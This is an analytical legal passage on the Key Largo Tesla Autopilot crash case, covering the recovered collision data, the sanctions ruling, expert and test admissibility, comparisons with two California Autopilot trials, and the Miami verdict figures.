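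Tesla (2025) also argued in its post-trial motion that a geofence would have been of little use because Autopilot followed lane markings picked up by cameras and did not depend on maps. But the 45 mph limit applied only off highways, so the software must have had some way to tell that Card Sound Road was not a highway. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said map data in the car's computer marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. That evidence suggests a geofence was feasible, but it doesn't show that one would have prevented the crash, since McGee could also have sped and dropped his phone with Autopilot off.

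### What the car recorded

Tesla did not dispute that the car detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe while McGee was reaching for his phone. Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking can both work at speeds up to 90 mph, but neither activated. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted and displayed a visual alert. The car did not indicate why Autopilot aborted.

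An augmented video gives more detail by overlaying the camera footage with data on what the software identified and planned. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui, describes the version the jury watched. In it, the software marks a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. In an earlier filing, the plaintiffs said the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet.

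At a steady 62 mph the car covered about 91 feet per second, which makes it possible to put these events in order:

| Time before impact | Distance to the Tahoe | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 66 seconds | not stated | The dashboard warns that cruise control will not brake |
| At least 3.8 seconds | More than 350 feet | Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs |
| 1.9 seconds | 170 feet | The video marks a vehicle |
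| 1.65 seconds | 150 feet | Autopilot aborts |
| 1.3 seconds | 116 feet | The video marks a pedestrian |

The abort came just after the software marked a vehicle. This timing is consistent with the Tahoe having triggered the abort but does not prove it, and the distances are approximate.

The difference between 170 and 350 feet matters because a car braking hard from 62 mph on a dry road needs very roughly 130 to 180 feet to stop. Braking at 170 feet might have stopped the Model S just short of the Tahoe, or at least made the impact much slower, while braking at 350 feet would almost certainly have prevented it. A warning at 170 feet would have given a driver who was looking at the floor less than two seconds to react.

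The two sides counted the warnings differently. According to the June order, McGee received no alerts between the cruise-control notice and the crash, although it also records a visual alert when Autopilot aborted. Tesla counted one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. Both accounts can be roughly right if most of Tesla's alerts came in the nine seconds before the cruise-control notice. The court found that the car did not warn McGee of the obstacles themselves.

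The logs also recorded 23 strikeouts in the three months that McGee owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and kept using Autopilot. On his last drive, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have caused another strikeout. Tesla had all of this in its records but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

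Tesla said the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last twenty seconds before the crash, and argued that he was therefore driving. But for at least part of that time he was looking for his phone, and a steering-wheel sensor cannot detect where a driver is looking. According to Electrek, the plaintiffs' lawyer Brett Schreiber said at trial that the data showed McGee's hands off the wheel. NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla objected that this opinion came five years after the crash and concerned an unrelated investigation.

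### Why didn't the car brake?

The records settled occurrence, since the car detected the obstacles and did not react to them. They did not settle the cause.

Much of the pretrial argument concerned McGee's use of the accelerator. Both sides agreed that he had pressed the pedal no more than 20 percent of the way and that Autopilot stays on at that level. They disagreed over whether accelerating past the set speed had switched off the cruise control's braking and Automatic Emergency Braking, and the order did not resolve that dispute. How far he pressed the pedal may matter, because a light press is more ambiguous than a fully pressed pedal. In a later Texas crash, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and so overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

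In a fuller explanation after the trial, Tesla said that in 2019 its emergency braking and collision warning reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The Tahoe was parked off the road, and the Model S hit its side. Tesla said that systems that reacted to objects outside the lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily and might cause a crash with the car behind. It also said that the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which software gathers data for developing future features and has no connection to the brakes or steering.

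If that is correct, the braking system worked as Tesla had designed it, and the argument is about the design. The fact that the car detected the Tahoe would also prove less than it seems to, because the software that detected the Tahoe could not have stopped the car. Moore had never firmly concluded that Automatic Emergency Braking should have triggered.

Tesla's explanation has gaps. In the augmented video, the software's planned path runs straight through the Tahoe. Where a road ends in a T, a parked vehicle can be outside the lane and still directly in front of the car, so the Tahoe being "out of lane" doesn't explain why the software planned to drive through it. The explanation also doesn't account for the abort, and it comes from the losing side's brief, which is meant to persuade. A log of the reason for each decision not to brake would have been better evidence than either side's reconstruction.

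Responsibility depended on McGee's testimony, because a vehicle log cannot show what a driver believed the system would do. He testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely and to react to a stop sign, but that he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

### Where the recording went

Judge Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, April 14, 2025) describes how Tesla normally collects and stores crash data. After a crash, the car's Autopilot computer packs its data into a single file, called the collision snapshot, and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's servers unpack the file and distribute its contents across a storage system. Employees can find the data through an index, using the identification number of the car's computer or of the trip.

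The car sent the file to Tesla that night. Server logs showed that Tesla had stored it since 9:16 p.m. Florida time (6:16 p.m. Pacific), two minutes after the crash, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that drew on the trial transcripts. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car automatically "unlinked" its own copy, which marked it for deletion. According to testimony, this step was standard practice.

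Corporal David Riso, who led the Florida Highway Patrol's investigation, contacted Tesla about the data in May 2019. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and should write a letter, then told him what to put in it. Tesla sent him the owner's manual and data from the car's entertainment system, including call logs. He never received the Autopilot data, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial*.

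In June, Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that account after it found evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. Moore explained that starting the computer launches automatic processes, such as software updates, that could have overwritten the snapshot.

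When the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in 2023, Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and diagnostic logs. It said it had searched for both identification numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. At a hearing in May 2024 it told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already handed over.

That August the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for examining it. The hacker worked from a forensic copy, which duplicates everything on a memory chip, including files marked for deletion. In a Starbucks near the Miami airport, he found the snapshot data within minutes, along with a confirmation that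 Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the file had been on its servers since the crash. Electrek dates that admission to May 2025, but the sanctions order recorded it in April.

### Negligence or concealment?

The plaintiffs asked Judge Bloom for either a default judgment, which would have given them a win without a trial, or a ruling that treated the Autopilot defect as proven. They alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers, and that Tesla had steered Riso away from it and tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They called it "inconceivable" that their expert could read the data and Tesla could not. They also pointed out that Tesla was producing augmented videos in two California cases at the time.

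Tesla replied that it had made an honest mistake, or at worst a negligent one. It said it had searched where such files normally appear and had no reason to try the hacker's untested recovery methods. Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith later told the Post that the company had been "clumsy", and told the jury, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did." He said the recording helped Tesla because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

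Judge Bloom found that Tesla could have searched more thoroughly, but was not persuaded that it had withheld or tried to destroy evidence on purpose. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data, including lawyers' and experts' fees. The harsher penalties required proof of bad faith and of harm to the plaintiffs' case. The trial was three months away, the plaintiffs had all the data, and they did not claim that their experts lacked time to study it.

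The judge had read the depositions and both sides' briefs and did not find a deliberate cover-up, though Electrek accuses Tesla of one. Her ruling deserves more weight than a news site's reading of the transcripts. Still, part of the story remains unexplained. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. Law360 reported during the trial that a Tesla software engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved. Somebody may have removed the database entry while the file itself stayed in storage. That would fit both Tesla's failed searches and the later discovery of the file, but we still would not know who removed the entry or why.

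The finding that the delay had not harmed the plaintiffs' case depended on the Highway Patrol having kept the computers. Without them, the plaintiffs would have had little evidence to challenge Tesla's statement that the car never sent the file. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it after a similar accident today.

At trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers called the augmented video the most important evidence, according to a CBS News report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Tesla Had Fatal Crash Recording*. They also made the delay part of their case, with three witnesses who testified only about Tesla's handling of the data. In its request for a new trial, Tesla argued that the evidence about its handling of the data was irrelevant, because what a company does with data after a crash cannot show that the car was defective beforehand.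 By Tesla's account, the judge eventually ruled that this evidence was not relevant to punitive damages, but she refused to tell the jury to disregard it and let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt".

Tesla's point about relevance is serious for a strict liability claim. In closing, the plaintiffs also invited jurors to reason much as they would under an adverse inference, although the judge had found no intent to hide anything. She still refused to order a new trial, and wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Nobody can tell how much the missing file contributed to the verdict.

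## Which expert opinions and tests did the judge let the Key Largo jury hear?

Florida law requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, so the Key Largo claimants could not get to trial on the recovered recording alone. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to exclude their experts and argued that, without them, nothing linked Autopilot to the crash. In her order of June 26, 2025, she admitted most of the experts' testimony and, because of that evidence, let the design-defect claim go to trial.

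Nobody disputed the qualifications of the claimants' two main experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, so the argument was mostly about reliability. A judge usually asks whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has passed peer review, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it. An engineer may rely on experience instead but must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. Lawyers call an opinion with no such explanation *ipse dixit*, Latin for "he himself said it". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled as follows:

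| Expert | Subject | Basis | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | Driver monitoring | Log data, talks with owners | Admitted |
| Moore | Use outside the design domain | Manual, Tesla's records, rivals' designs | Admitted |
| Moore | No warning or braking | Log data, augmented video | Admitted |
| Moore | Driver training | Assertion | Excluded |
| Moore | "Beta" software | Assertion | Excluded |
| Cummings | Use outside the design domain | Manual, rivals' designs, safety board's advice | Admitted |
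| Cummings | Driver monitoring | Regulators' findings, industry practice | Admitted |
| Cummings | No warning or braking | Augmented video, driver's testimony | Admitted |
| Cummings | Warnings and training | Driver's testimony, Tesla's experts, a survey | Admitted |
| Harrington (for Tesla) | Crash tests, phase one | Daylight, 25 mph, from behind | Excluded |
| Harrington (for Tesla) | Crash tests, phases two and three | Night, about 60 mph, broadside | Admitted |

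### Would a week without Autopilot have prevented the crash?

Moore argued, based on the car's log, that Tesla should have disabled Autopilot for a week after every strikeout. McGee had Autopilot on for 84 to 91 percent of his driving time. He received a warning about every ten miles and a strikeout on roughly every commute, a 100-mile trip he made two or three times a week. After a strikeout, he took 2.5 minutes on average to reset the system.

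Tesla objected that a week-long suspension would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off on the night of the crash. Judge Bloom called this argument persuasive but admitted the opinion anyway. She quoted an earlier appeals court ruling that Daubert "does not require certainty; it requires only reliability", and left Tesla's lawyers to raise the weakness before the jury.

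She did not do the arithmetic, but the result favors Moore. If McGee struck out about once per commute, each strikeout would have suspended his access to Autopilot for the next two or three commutes, so it would have been off on most of his trips. Even if Autopilot had been available when he started the last drive, he struck out during that drive, before the crash. This estimate assumes that the suspensions would not have changed his habits.

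Moore argued in the alternative that they would have changed McGee's habits, because he plainly hated to be without Autopilot and the threat of losing it for a week would have made him more careful. Judge Bloom found the two arguments consistent, since McGee would either have improved or have lost the system. But a driver can avoid strikeouts by resting a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere, as McGee may have done just before the crash. The threat of suspension might have taught him to keep his hands on the wheel without making him watch the road.

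To support the deterrence argument, Moore cited what he called an empirical study of owners who used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance package, which had similar lockouts. The study consisted of conversations, and Tesla pointed out that Moore had recorded no names, dates or numbers. Judge Bloom agreed that this was hardly an empirical study, but accepted the conversations as part of Moore's experience.

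The judge also relied on Tesla's conduct. Tesla said there was no evidence that a seven-day suspension would alter drivers' behavior, yet it had since introduced one. She wrote that Tesla would be "hard-pressed" to argue that it had done so without considering the safety benefit. The inference is reasonable, but it concerns what Tesla believed, not whether suspensions changed drivers' behavior. Cummings described suspension as part of the remedy in Tesla's December 2023 recall, which followed a federal investigation, so Tesla may have adopted it partly to satisfy the regulator. A comparison of drivers' strikeouts before and after the change would have been much better evidence for either side.

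### Roads outside the design domain

Moore also argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for. He took the system's limits from Tesla's manual, its public statements and its employees' records, and compared them with Card Sound Road, which had cross traffic, cyclists, sharp curves and no center divider. Besides the map data, he pointed to Autosteer's existing "Unavailable" state, which Tesla could have used there. One of Tesla's experts admitted that in 2019 the company could have confined Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for but chose not to.

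Tesla repeated its Level 2 argument, but Judge Bloom was not convinced that the driver's judgment could be the only safeguard. Tesla itself blocked Autosteer and cruise control when a seatbelt was unfastened, a door was open or the headlights were off.

The evidence about other carmakers was weaker than it looked. Moore referred to at least two manufacturers that already restricted their systems, and Cummings named General Motors and Ford. Tesla said that only General Motors could restrict its system this way in 2019, and that General Motors' hands-free system needed stricter limits. Tesla seems to be right about the number. The claimants' brief listed Cadillac and General Motors, but Cadillac is a General Motors brand, and Ford did not launch BlueCruise until 2021. One example is enough to show that the restriction was possible, but not that it was common practice. Judge Bloom left the comparison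 to the jury.

### Why she excluded two of Moore's opinions

Judge Bloom excluded Moore's opinion that Tesla trained new owners too little. He had spoken to more than fifty Tesla customers who had received no training, but he did not explain what Tesla should have taught them or how that training would have made this crash less likely. She had accepted his conversations with owners about suspensions because those owners told him that fear of a lockout kept them attentive, whereas his conversations about training showed only that the owners had received none.

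The judge excluded Moore's opinion on "beta" software for a similar reason. Tesla labeled Autosteer a beta feature, and Moore wrote that this exposed McGee to significant risk. Asked to explain, he said the opinion "speaks for itself". He did not say what Tesla meant by "beta" or why beta software is more dangerous than a finished version. Cummings could still discuss the subject, because Tesla had challenged only Moore's opinion about it.

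### Mary Cummings

Cummings, a specialist in autonomous systems and AI safety, offered four opinions, and Judge Bloom admitted them all. Her opinion on training was admitted, unlike Moore's, because she tied it to testimony. McGee had received no instruction, and Tesla's experts confirmed that the company provided no formal training and that drivers learned mostly by trial and error. McGee had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car, so it was reasonable to infer that he would have taken more care if he had known its limits.

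Cummings had no scientific study behind this opinion, and she conceded that she had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. The closest evidence was a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. A minority of that size still matters when many thousands of people drive the cars, but the survey is weak evidence of what McGee believed, and his own testimony was far stronger.

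On the design domain, Cummings cited a passage in the manual saying that Tesla would label only barriers on or near freeways and highways for the car's vision software to recognize. She concluded that Autopilot was effectively blind to obstacles elsewhere. This fits poorly with the car's data, since the software did detect the Tahoe and a pedestrian. Tesla did not raise that objection, arguing instead that no standards body had recommended a restriction. Judge Bloom replied that a product can meet industry standards and still be defective.

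Cummings said that a camera monitoring the driver's face would work better than the steering-wheel sensor, which the NTSB had called a "poor surrogate" for a driver's attention. Tesla replied that the sensor was irrelevant because McGee's hands were on the wheel. Judge Bloom thought that fact helped the claimants, since McGee had been holding the wheel without paying attention and the sensor could not detect that.

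Judge Bloom found some of Cummings's deposition remarks inflammatory and barred her from repeating them. Tesla also wanted one of the two experts excluded because their testimony overlapped. Bloom declined, comparing them to a quarterback and a physicist explaining the best way to throw a football, and left any real repetition to be dealt with at trial.

### Tesla's crash tests on other makers' cars

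Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested the 2019 Mercedes-Benz S560, Subaru Legacy and Volvo S60. Tesla offered the tests to prove that no 2019 car had a warning or braking system that would have prevented the crash. If so, the lack of warning and braking was due to the limits of the technology at the time, not a flaw in Autopilot.

The claimants relied on the rule of substantial similarity, which requires a party that recreates an accident for the jury to match the original conditions closely enough for a fair comparison on the point at issue. Jurors may otherwise treat a staged crash as a replay of the real one. The rule does not apply to a demonstration of a general scientific principle, such as how vehicles roll over.

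Tesla argued that only phase three was a recreation, and that phases one and two only demonstrated what 2019 technology could do. Judge Bloom rejected the distinction. Tesla wanted jurors to infer from every phase that no car could have avoided this crash, so all three had to resemble the crash.

Judge Bloom excluded phase one of the tests because it gave no insight into McGee's situation. In that phase, the cars approached the rear of a dummy vehicle in their own lane, in daylight, at 25 mph. McGee had been driving nearly 40 mph faster, at night, toward the side of a vehicle outside his lane.

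In phase two, the cars drove at about 60 mph, at night, toward the side of a target. Harrington used a dummy vehicle, then a 2010 Tahoe like the one McGee hit, and then a Tahoe partly hidden behind road signs. The test drivers steered away at a cone 141 feet short of the target, about 1.6 seconds before they would have hit it. The claimants objected that the drivers swerved and that the tests had no stop sign or flashing light. Judge Bloom admitted the phase two tests because they covered only the collision warning and matched the crash up to the moment when a warning should have sounded. Little information was probably lost by swerving, because a warning after the cone would have given a driver almost no time to brake.

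In phase three, a robot drove each test car toward a black Tahoe, and Harrington tested automatic braking as well as the warning. He recreated the scene with a stop sign, a row of road signs and a red light that flashed with the timing he had measured from the Tesla's camera footage. Judge Bloom admitted this phase too.

The claimants' best objection was that Harrington had left the driver-assistance systems off in all the test cars. Tesla said this matched the crash because McGee had overridden Autopilot with the accelerator. Whether he had overridden it was in dispute, so Judge Bloom could not say which setup matched the crash. She planned to tell the jurors that the systems were off and let them decide whether Autopilot had been fully engaged in McGee's car.

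A car's failure to warn at night proves little unless its warning system works in ordinary conditions, and the judge excluded phase one, which could have checked this. The tests she admitted also addressed only the missing warning and braking. Even if every car failed them, Tesla could still have suspended McGee's use of Autopilot or kept Autopilot off Card Sound Road.

### Three earlier crashes, but not 229 others

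The claimants also wanted jurors to hear about other Autopilot crashes, and Tesla asked the judge to exclude all of them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*, issued on June 30, 2025, addressed both sides' pretrial requests about what the jury could hear. Judge Bloom postponed her decision on the other crashes and gave the claimants a week to supply details of each one, including the car's model and year, the date, the differences in software, the type of collision and whether Autopilot was on.

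She decided on July 13, the day before the trial was due to start. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), allowed evidence of three crashes:

- **Brown (2016):** A driver relied too heavily on Autopilot in a 2015 Model S.
- **Kanagawa, Japan:** A Model X was following a slower vehicle, which moved aside to pass an obstruction. The Tesla then accelerated, and according to the claimants its sensors failed to detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians.
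- **Banner:** A Model 3 struck a semi-truck crossing a highway at 68 mph, a few months before the Key Largo crash. The driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier.

Earlier accidents, like tests, must be substantially similar to the crash at issue. The party offering them must also show that they are not too old and that their value as evidence outweighs the risk of prejudice. Tesla pointed out that none of the three drivers in the earlier crashes had been pressing the accelerator, holding the wheel or reaching for a dropped object, and that none had hit a vehicle parked sideways off the road. Judge Bloom answered that the degree of similarity required depends on the purpose of the evidence. One driver had been watching a movie, another was asleep and the third was distracted for unknown reasons. The crashes could therefore show that Tesla had notice, before McGee's crash,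 that its monitoring did not keep drivers attentive.

This reasoning works well for notice but less well for the claim that Autopilot should have braked. In June, Judge Bloom excluded phase one of Harrington's tests partly because approaching a vehicle from behind differs materially from approaching its side. In July, she wrote that Tesla had not shown that the target's orientation affected whether its cars would recognize a hazard. Yet Moore, the claimants' own expert, had listed the Tahoe's orientation among the likely reasons the car did not react.

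Judge Bloom excluded the other 229 crashes, 211 of them from an NHTSA report and 18 from Tesla's own admissions in the lawsuit. The claimants said that in every one Autopilot was on and the driver was not paying enough attention. They did not give the car models, say which crashes came before McGee's, or describe what the cars had hit. Without those facts, she could not judge whether the crashes were similar to McGee's. She excluded the NHTSA report along with them.

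### Regulators' findings and Tesla's recall

Federal law bars the NTSB's accident reports, including its conclusions on probable cause, from civil trials, so the claimants could use only its investigators' factual reports to prove the three crashes. The rule also limited their experts, because Cummings had drawn on the board's conclusions about the steering-wheel sensor.

Robert Sumwalt, a former head of the NTSB, was to testify that Tesla alone had failed to answer the board's safety recommendation and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had once hung up on him. Judge Bloom excluded both points. Nobody could say why Musk had ended the call, so jurors would have had to guess. The claimants had other ways to prove that Tesla had not answered the recommendation, such as questioning a Tesla representative.

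Judge Bloom admitted the 2023 recall only as evidence that a precaution was feasible. Claimants may not use safety improvements that a company makes after an accident to prove fault, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them, but the rule lets claimants use them to prove feasibility. She thought feasibility was in dispute because Tesla called its technology state of the art, although she noted that Tesla did not contest the feasibility of the recall update. The rule did not stop her from considering Tesla's suspension policy when she ruled on Moore's opinion, since judges deciding what to admit may look at evidence that jurors cannot.

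The evidence of rivals' designs and earlier warnings also let the claim for punitive damages proceed. These damages punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In February 2025, a Florida appeal court had refused to allow such a claim over the Banner crash, finding that Autopilot was state of the art. Judge Bloom said the appeal court had ruled at an earlier stage, apparently without evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

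### What Musk said and what buyers expected

Tesla wanted to keep out Musk's public statements and its own promotional videos. Musk said in 2016 that the car's radar would detect anything large or metallic, even "an alien spaceship", and begin braking whether or not Autopilot was on. Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would make driving less safe, probably within a year. Tesla said in a 2016 video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. It had staged parts of that video, and one car crashed during filming.

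There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard the statements, and he did not believe Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. Judge Bloom admitted the material anyway because the design claim depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect, not on what McGee had heard. Tesla said that Musk was describing future, fully self-driving cars, and that a blog post published with the video made this clear. She answered that people could have watched the video without reading the post. She allowed Tesla to object at trial to any statement plainly about the future.

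Musk's remarks on braking are closely relevant to the crash because they describe a car stopping for a dense object in its path. His prediction for the following year is weaker evidence of what a buyer would expect in April 2019. Tesla could also point to its manual, which told drivers that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 50 mph and that emergency braking was not designed to avoid a collision. McGee had never read the manual, which was available on the car's touchscreen, and Judge Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla had made it too hard to use.

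Tesla also argued, in its unsuccessful request for a new trial, that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026).

The same statements could not support a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation, the theory on which Moffatt won against Air Canada. Under Florida law, the injured person must have relied on the false statement. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, and Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that earlier cases of this kind had not involved a third-party victim. Judge Bloom dismissed the claim because there was no evidence that either of them had heard or relied on anything Tesla said.

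### Nobody had to explain the software

No expert established why the car detected the Tahoe and did nothing. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The claimants' lawyers said the link between the systems was "opaque" because complex algorithms ran them. Moore listed likely reasons: the Tahoe's orientation, visual noise, the lighting, the car's speed, and a lack of information about lanes and free space. Nothing in the June order suggests that anyone had tested these individually.

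Tesla argued that Cummings could not call the system defective without knowing how its parts interacted. Judge Bloom held that explaining those interactions was "unnecessary" because Florida lets a claimant prove a design defect through the consumer-expectation test. This test asks what an ordinary consumer would expect when using the product in a way the maker intended or could reasonably foresee. The Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that claimants using this test do not have to identify a safer alternative design, as they would under the risk-utility test, which compares risks with benefits.

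The test suits people injured by software whose workings only the manufacturer can inspect. The main argument against it is that ordinary people have no settled expectations about new technology, so jurors may demand something that no company can yet build. Tesla made a version of this argument when it said neither expert could name a car that would have stopped. But under Florida law, a manufacturer does not have to produce the safest possible design, and the claimant must still prove that the defect caused the injury.

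The choice of test probably mattered most for the claims about missing warning and braking. Under a risk-utility test, the claimants could have pointed to General Motors' road restrictions and Tesla's own later suspensions as safer designs. But they had no working example of a car that braked at night when approaching the side of a parked vehicle.

The lack of an explanation did hurt the claimants' manufacturing defect claim. A car has a manufacturing defect if it came out different from its design, and they had no evidence that McGee's did. They asked Judge Bloom to leave the question open because experts had not yet settled whether mistakes in AI software count as design or manufacturing defects. She dismissed the claim, writing that the novelty and complexity of AI did not relieve them of the burden of proof.

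## Why did juries in Autopilot trials reach opposite results?

Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California before it lost the Key Largo case in Miami. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by an injured driver, Justine Hsu. That October a Riverside jury rejected one over the death of another driver, Micah Lee. (Insurance Journal stated in its February 2026 report on the Miami case that earlier suits had ended without a trial, which is a mistake.) The three juries answered different questions:

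| | Los Angeles, April 2023 | Riverside, October 2023 | Miami, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The driver | Two passengers and the driver's estate | An injured bystander and the family of another |
| What the jury decided | Design of Autopilot and the airbag, concealment | Manufacturing defect in the steering | Design defect, failure to warn |
| Was Autopilot on? | Yes, according to Tesla's own filing | Disputed | Yes, but Tesla said the driver overrode it |
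| Result | Tesla not liable | Tesla not liable, by 9 votes to 3 | Tesla 33 percent responsible |

### A curb in Los Angeles

In 2019, Hsu's Model S swerved into a curb on a city street while Autopilot was on, and the airbag broke her jaw and knocked out teeth. According to Reuters' *US jury set to decide test case in Tesla Autopilot crash*, she alleged that both Autopilot and the airbag had design defects and asked for more than $3 million. Tesla replied that she had used Autopilot on city streets despite the manual's warning against it.

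The trial lasted three weeks, and three Tesla engineers testified. In closing arguments, Hsu's lawyer Anum Arshad said that one of Tesla's experts had admitted Autopilot could not perform as advertised, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US jury set to decide test case in Tesla Autopilot crash* (2023). The jury awarded Hsu nothing, finding that neither Autopilot nor the airbag had failed to perform safely and that Tesla had not intentionally concealed anything.

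Two jurors then explained their reasoning in *Tesla's Autopilot never claimed to be self-pilot* (Roy, Levine and Jin, 2023). Mitchell Vasseur said that Tesla had been "adamant about a driver needing to always be aware", and that Hsu would not have crashed if she had paid more attention. The foreperson, Olivia Apsher, pointed to the car's audible and visual warnings and said, "It's your vehicle." Their comments may not reflect the views of all twelve jurors, but they are better evidence of a jury's reasoning than anything reported from the other two trials.

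Hsu's lawyer, Donald Slavik, objected that the car's alert to put her hands on the wheel came less than a second before it hit the curb. Apsher's answer covers reminders in general but not that one, which was too late for Hsu to act on. Two years later, a main issue in Miami was how long Autopilot should let drivers take their hands off the wheel or stop paying attention before it reacts.

### Five seconds of data in Riverside

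Lee had owned his Model 3 for about seven weeks. On the night of June 29, 2019, he was driving Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son home from dinner when the car turned sharply right, left the freeway, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and both passengers suffered severe injuries. They asked the jury for $400 million plus punitive damages.

Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on. Tests found alcohol in his blood, but below the legal limit, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot Tech Found Not to Blame in Fatal Crash*.

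The claimants had little data to prove that Autopilot was on. MLG Attorneys at Law's *Plaintiffs' and Cross-Complainant's Trial Brief* (2023), which their lawyers filed before the trial, reports Tesla's position that fire damage had made the car's data irretrievable. The event data recorder, which stores basic measurements from the moments around a crash, survived and covered five seconds. The car held a steady speed until 1.3 seconds before impact, Lee was not pressing the accelerator, and the steering was steadier than the claimants thought a human could manage. Then the wheel turned about 40 degrees. The lawyers concluded that Autopilot had been driving and planned to have Molander testify that Lee had switched it on.

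The accelerator reading is weaker evidence than the lawyers claimed, because cruise control also holds a car at 73 mph with nobody touching the pedal, and a Tesla driver can use cruise control while steering by hand. The steering record is more relevant, but the brief cites no comparison with recordings of human drivers on a straight stretch of freeway. The lawyers also did not ask whether the car had sent a collision snapshot to Tesla's servers, as McGee's car had in Key Largo. They had less reason to ask in 2023, because the Key Largo snapshot did not surface until a year later.

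The brief conceded that what went wrong in Lee's car "cannot be known, yet the answer is immaterial". A manufacturing defect is a departure from what the maker intended, and Tesla did not intend its cars to steer into trees, so the claimants needed only to show that Autopilot, not Lee, had made the turn.

Michael Carey, for Tesla, told the jury that the wheel could have reached 43 degrees only if someone in the car had turned it, while the claimants' lawyer, Jonathan Michaels, said no driver could have turned it that far (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault*). A log of the software's steering commands would have shown directly whether the software turned the wheel.

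Michaels relied instead on Tesla's internal safety analysis from 2017, about two years before the crash. It listed an "incorrect steering command" involving an "excessive" steering angle. Tesla's lawyer answered that the analysis covered theoretical problems and did not identify a defect. Reuters' *Tesla wins first US Autopilot trial involving fatal crash* (2023) adds that Tesla later built a system to prevent Autopilot from making such a turn. The analysis shows that Tesla had considered this failure, but not that it happened in Lee's car. It also applied to the whole model line, so it supports a claim about the design better than a claim that one car was badly made.

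The claimants had also pleaded a design defect, but according to Reuters, the jurors were asked only whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering. Matthew Wansley, a law professor and former general counsel of a self-driving startup, said he would have found this confusing as a juror.

The jury found for Tesla, nine to three, on its fourth day of deliberations. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case, so one more dissenter would have prevented a verdict. Marquette University Law School later described this jury as having "no trouble" clearing Tesla, which does not fit the split or the length of the deliberations.

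### The Miami verdict in numbers

The Miami jurors heard from the claimants' experts Moore and Cummings and from Mendel Singer, a biostatistics specialist. According to CleanTechnica, they also heard parts of a deposition of Akshay Phatak, an engineer who worked on Autopilot's firmware. They deliberated for about seven hours.

According to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, the law firm Hanson Bridgett's summary of the verdict form and jury instructions, the jury held George McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the loss suffered by Naibel Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Dillon Angulo's injuries at $70 million. Tesla's share of these amounts was $19.5 million and $23.1 million, or about $43 million of the $129 million total. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Electrek reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle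 for $60 million before the trial.

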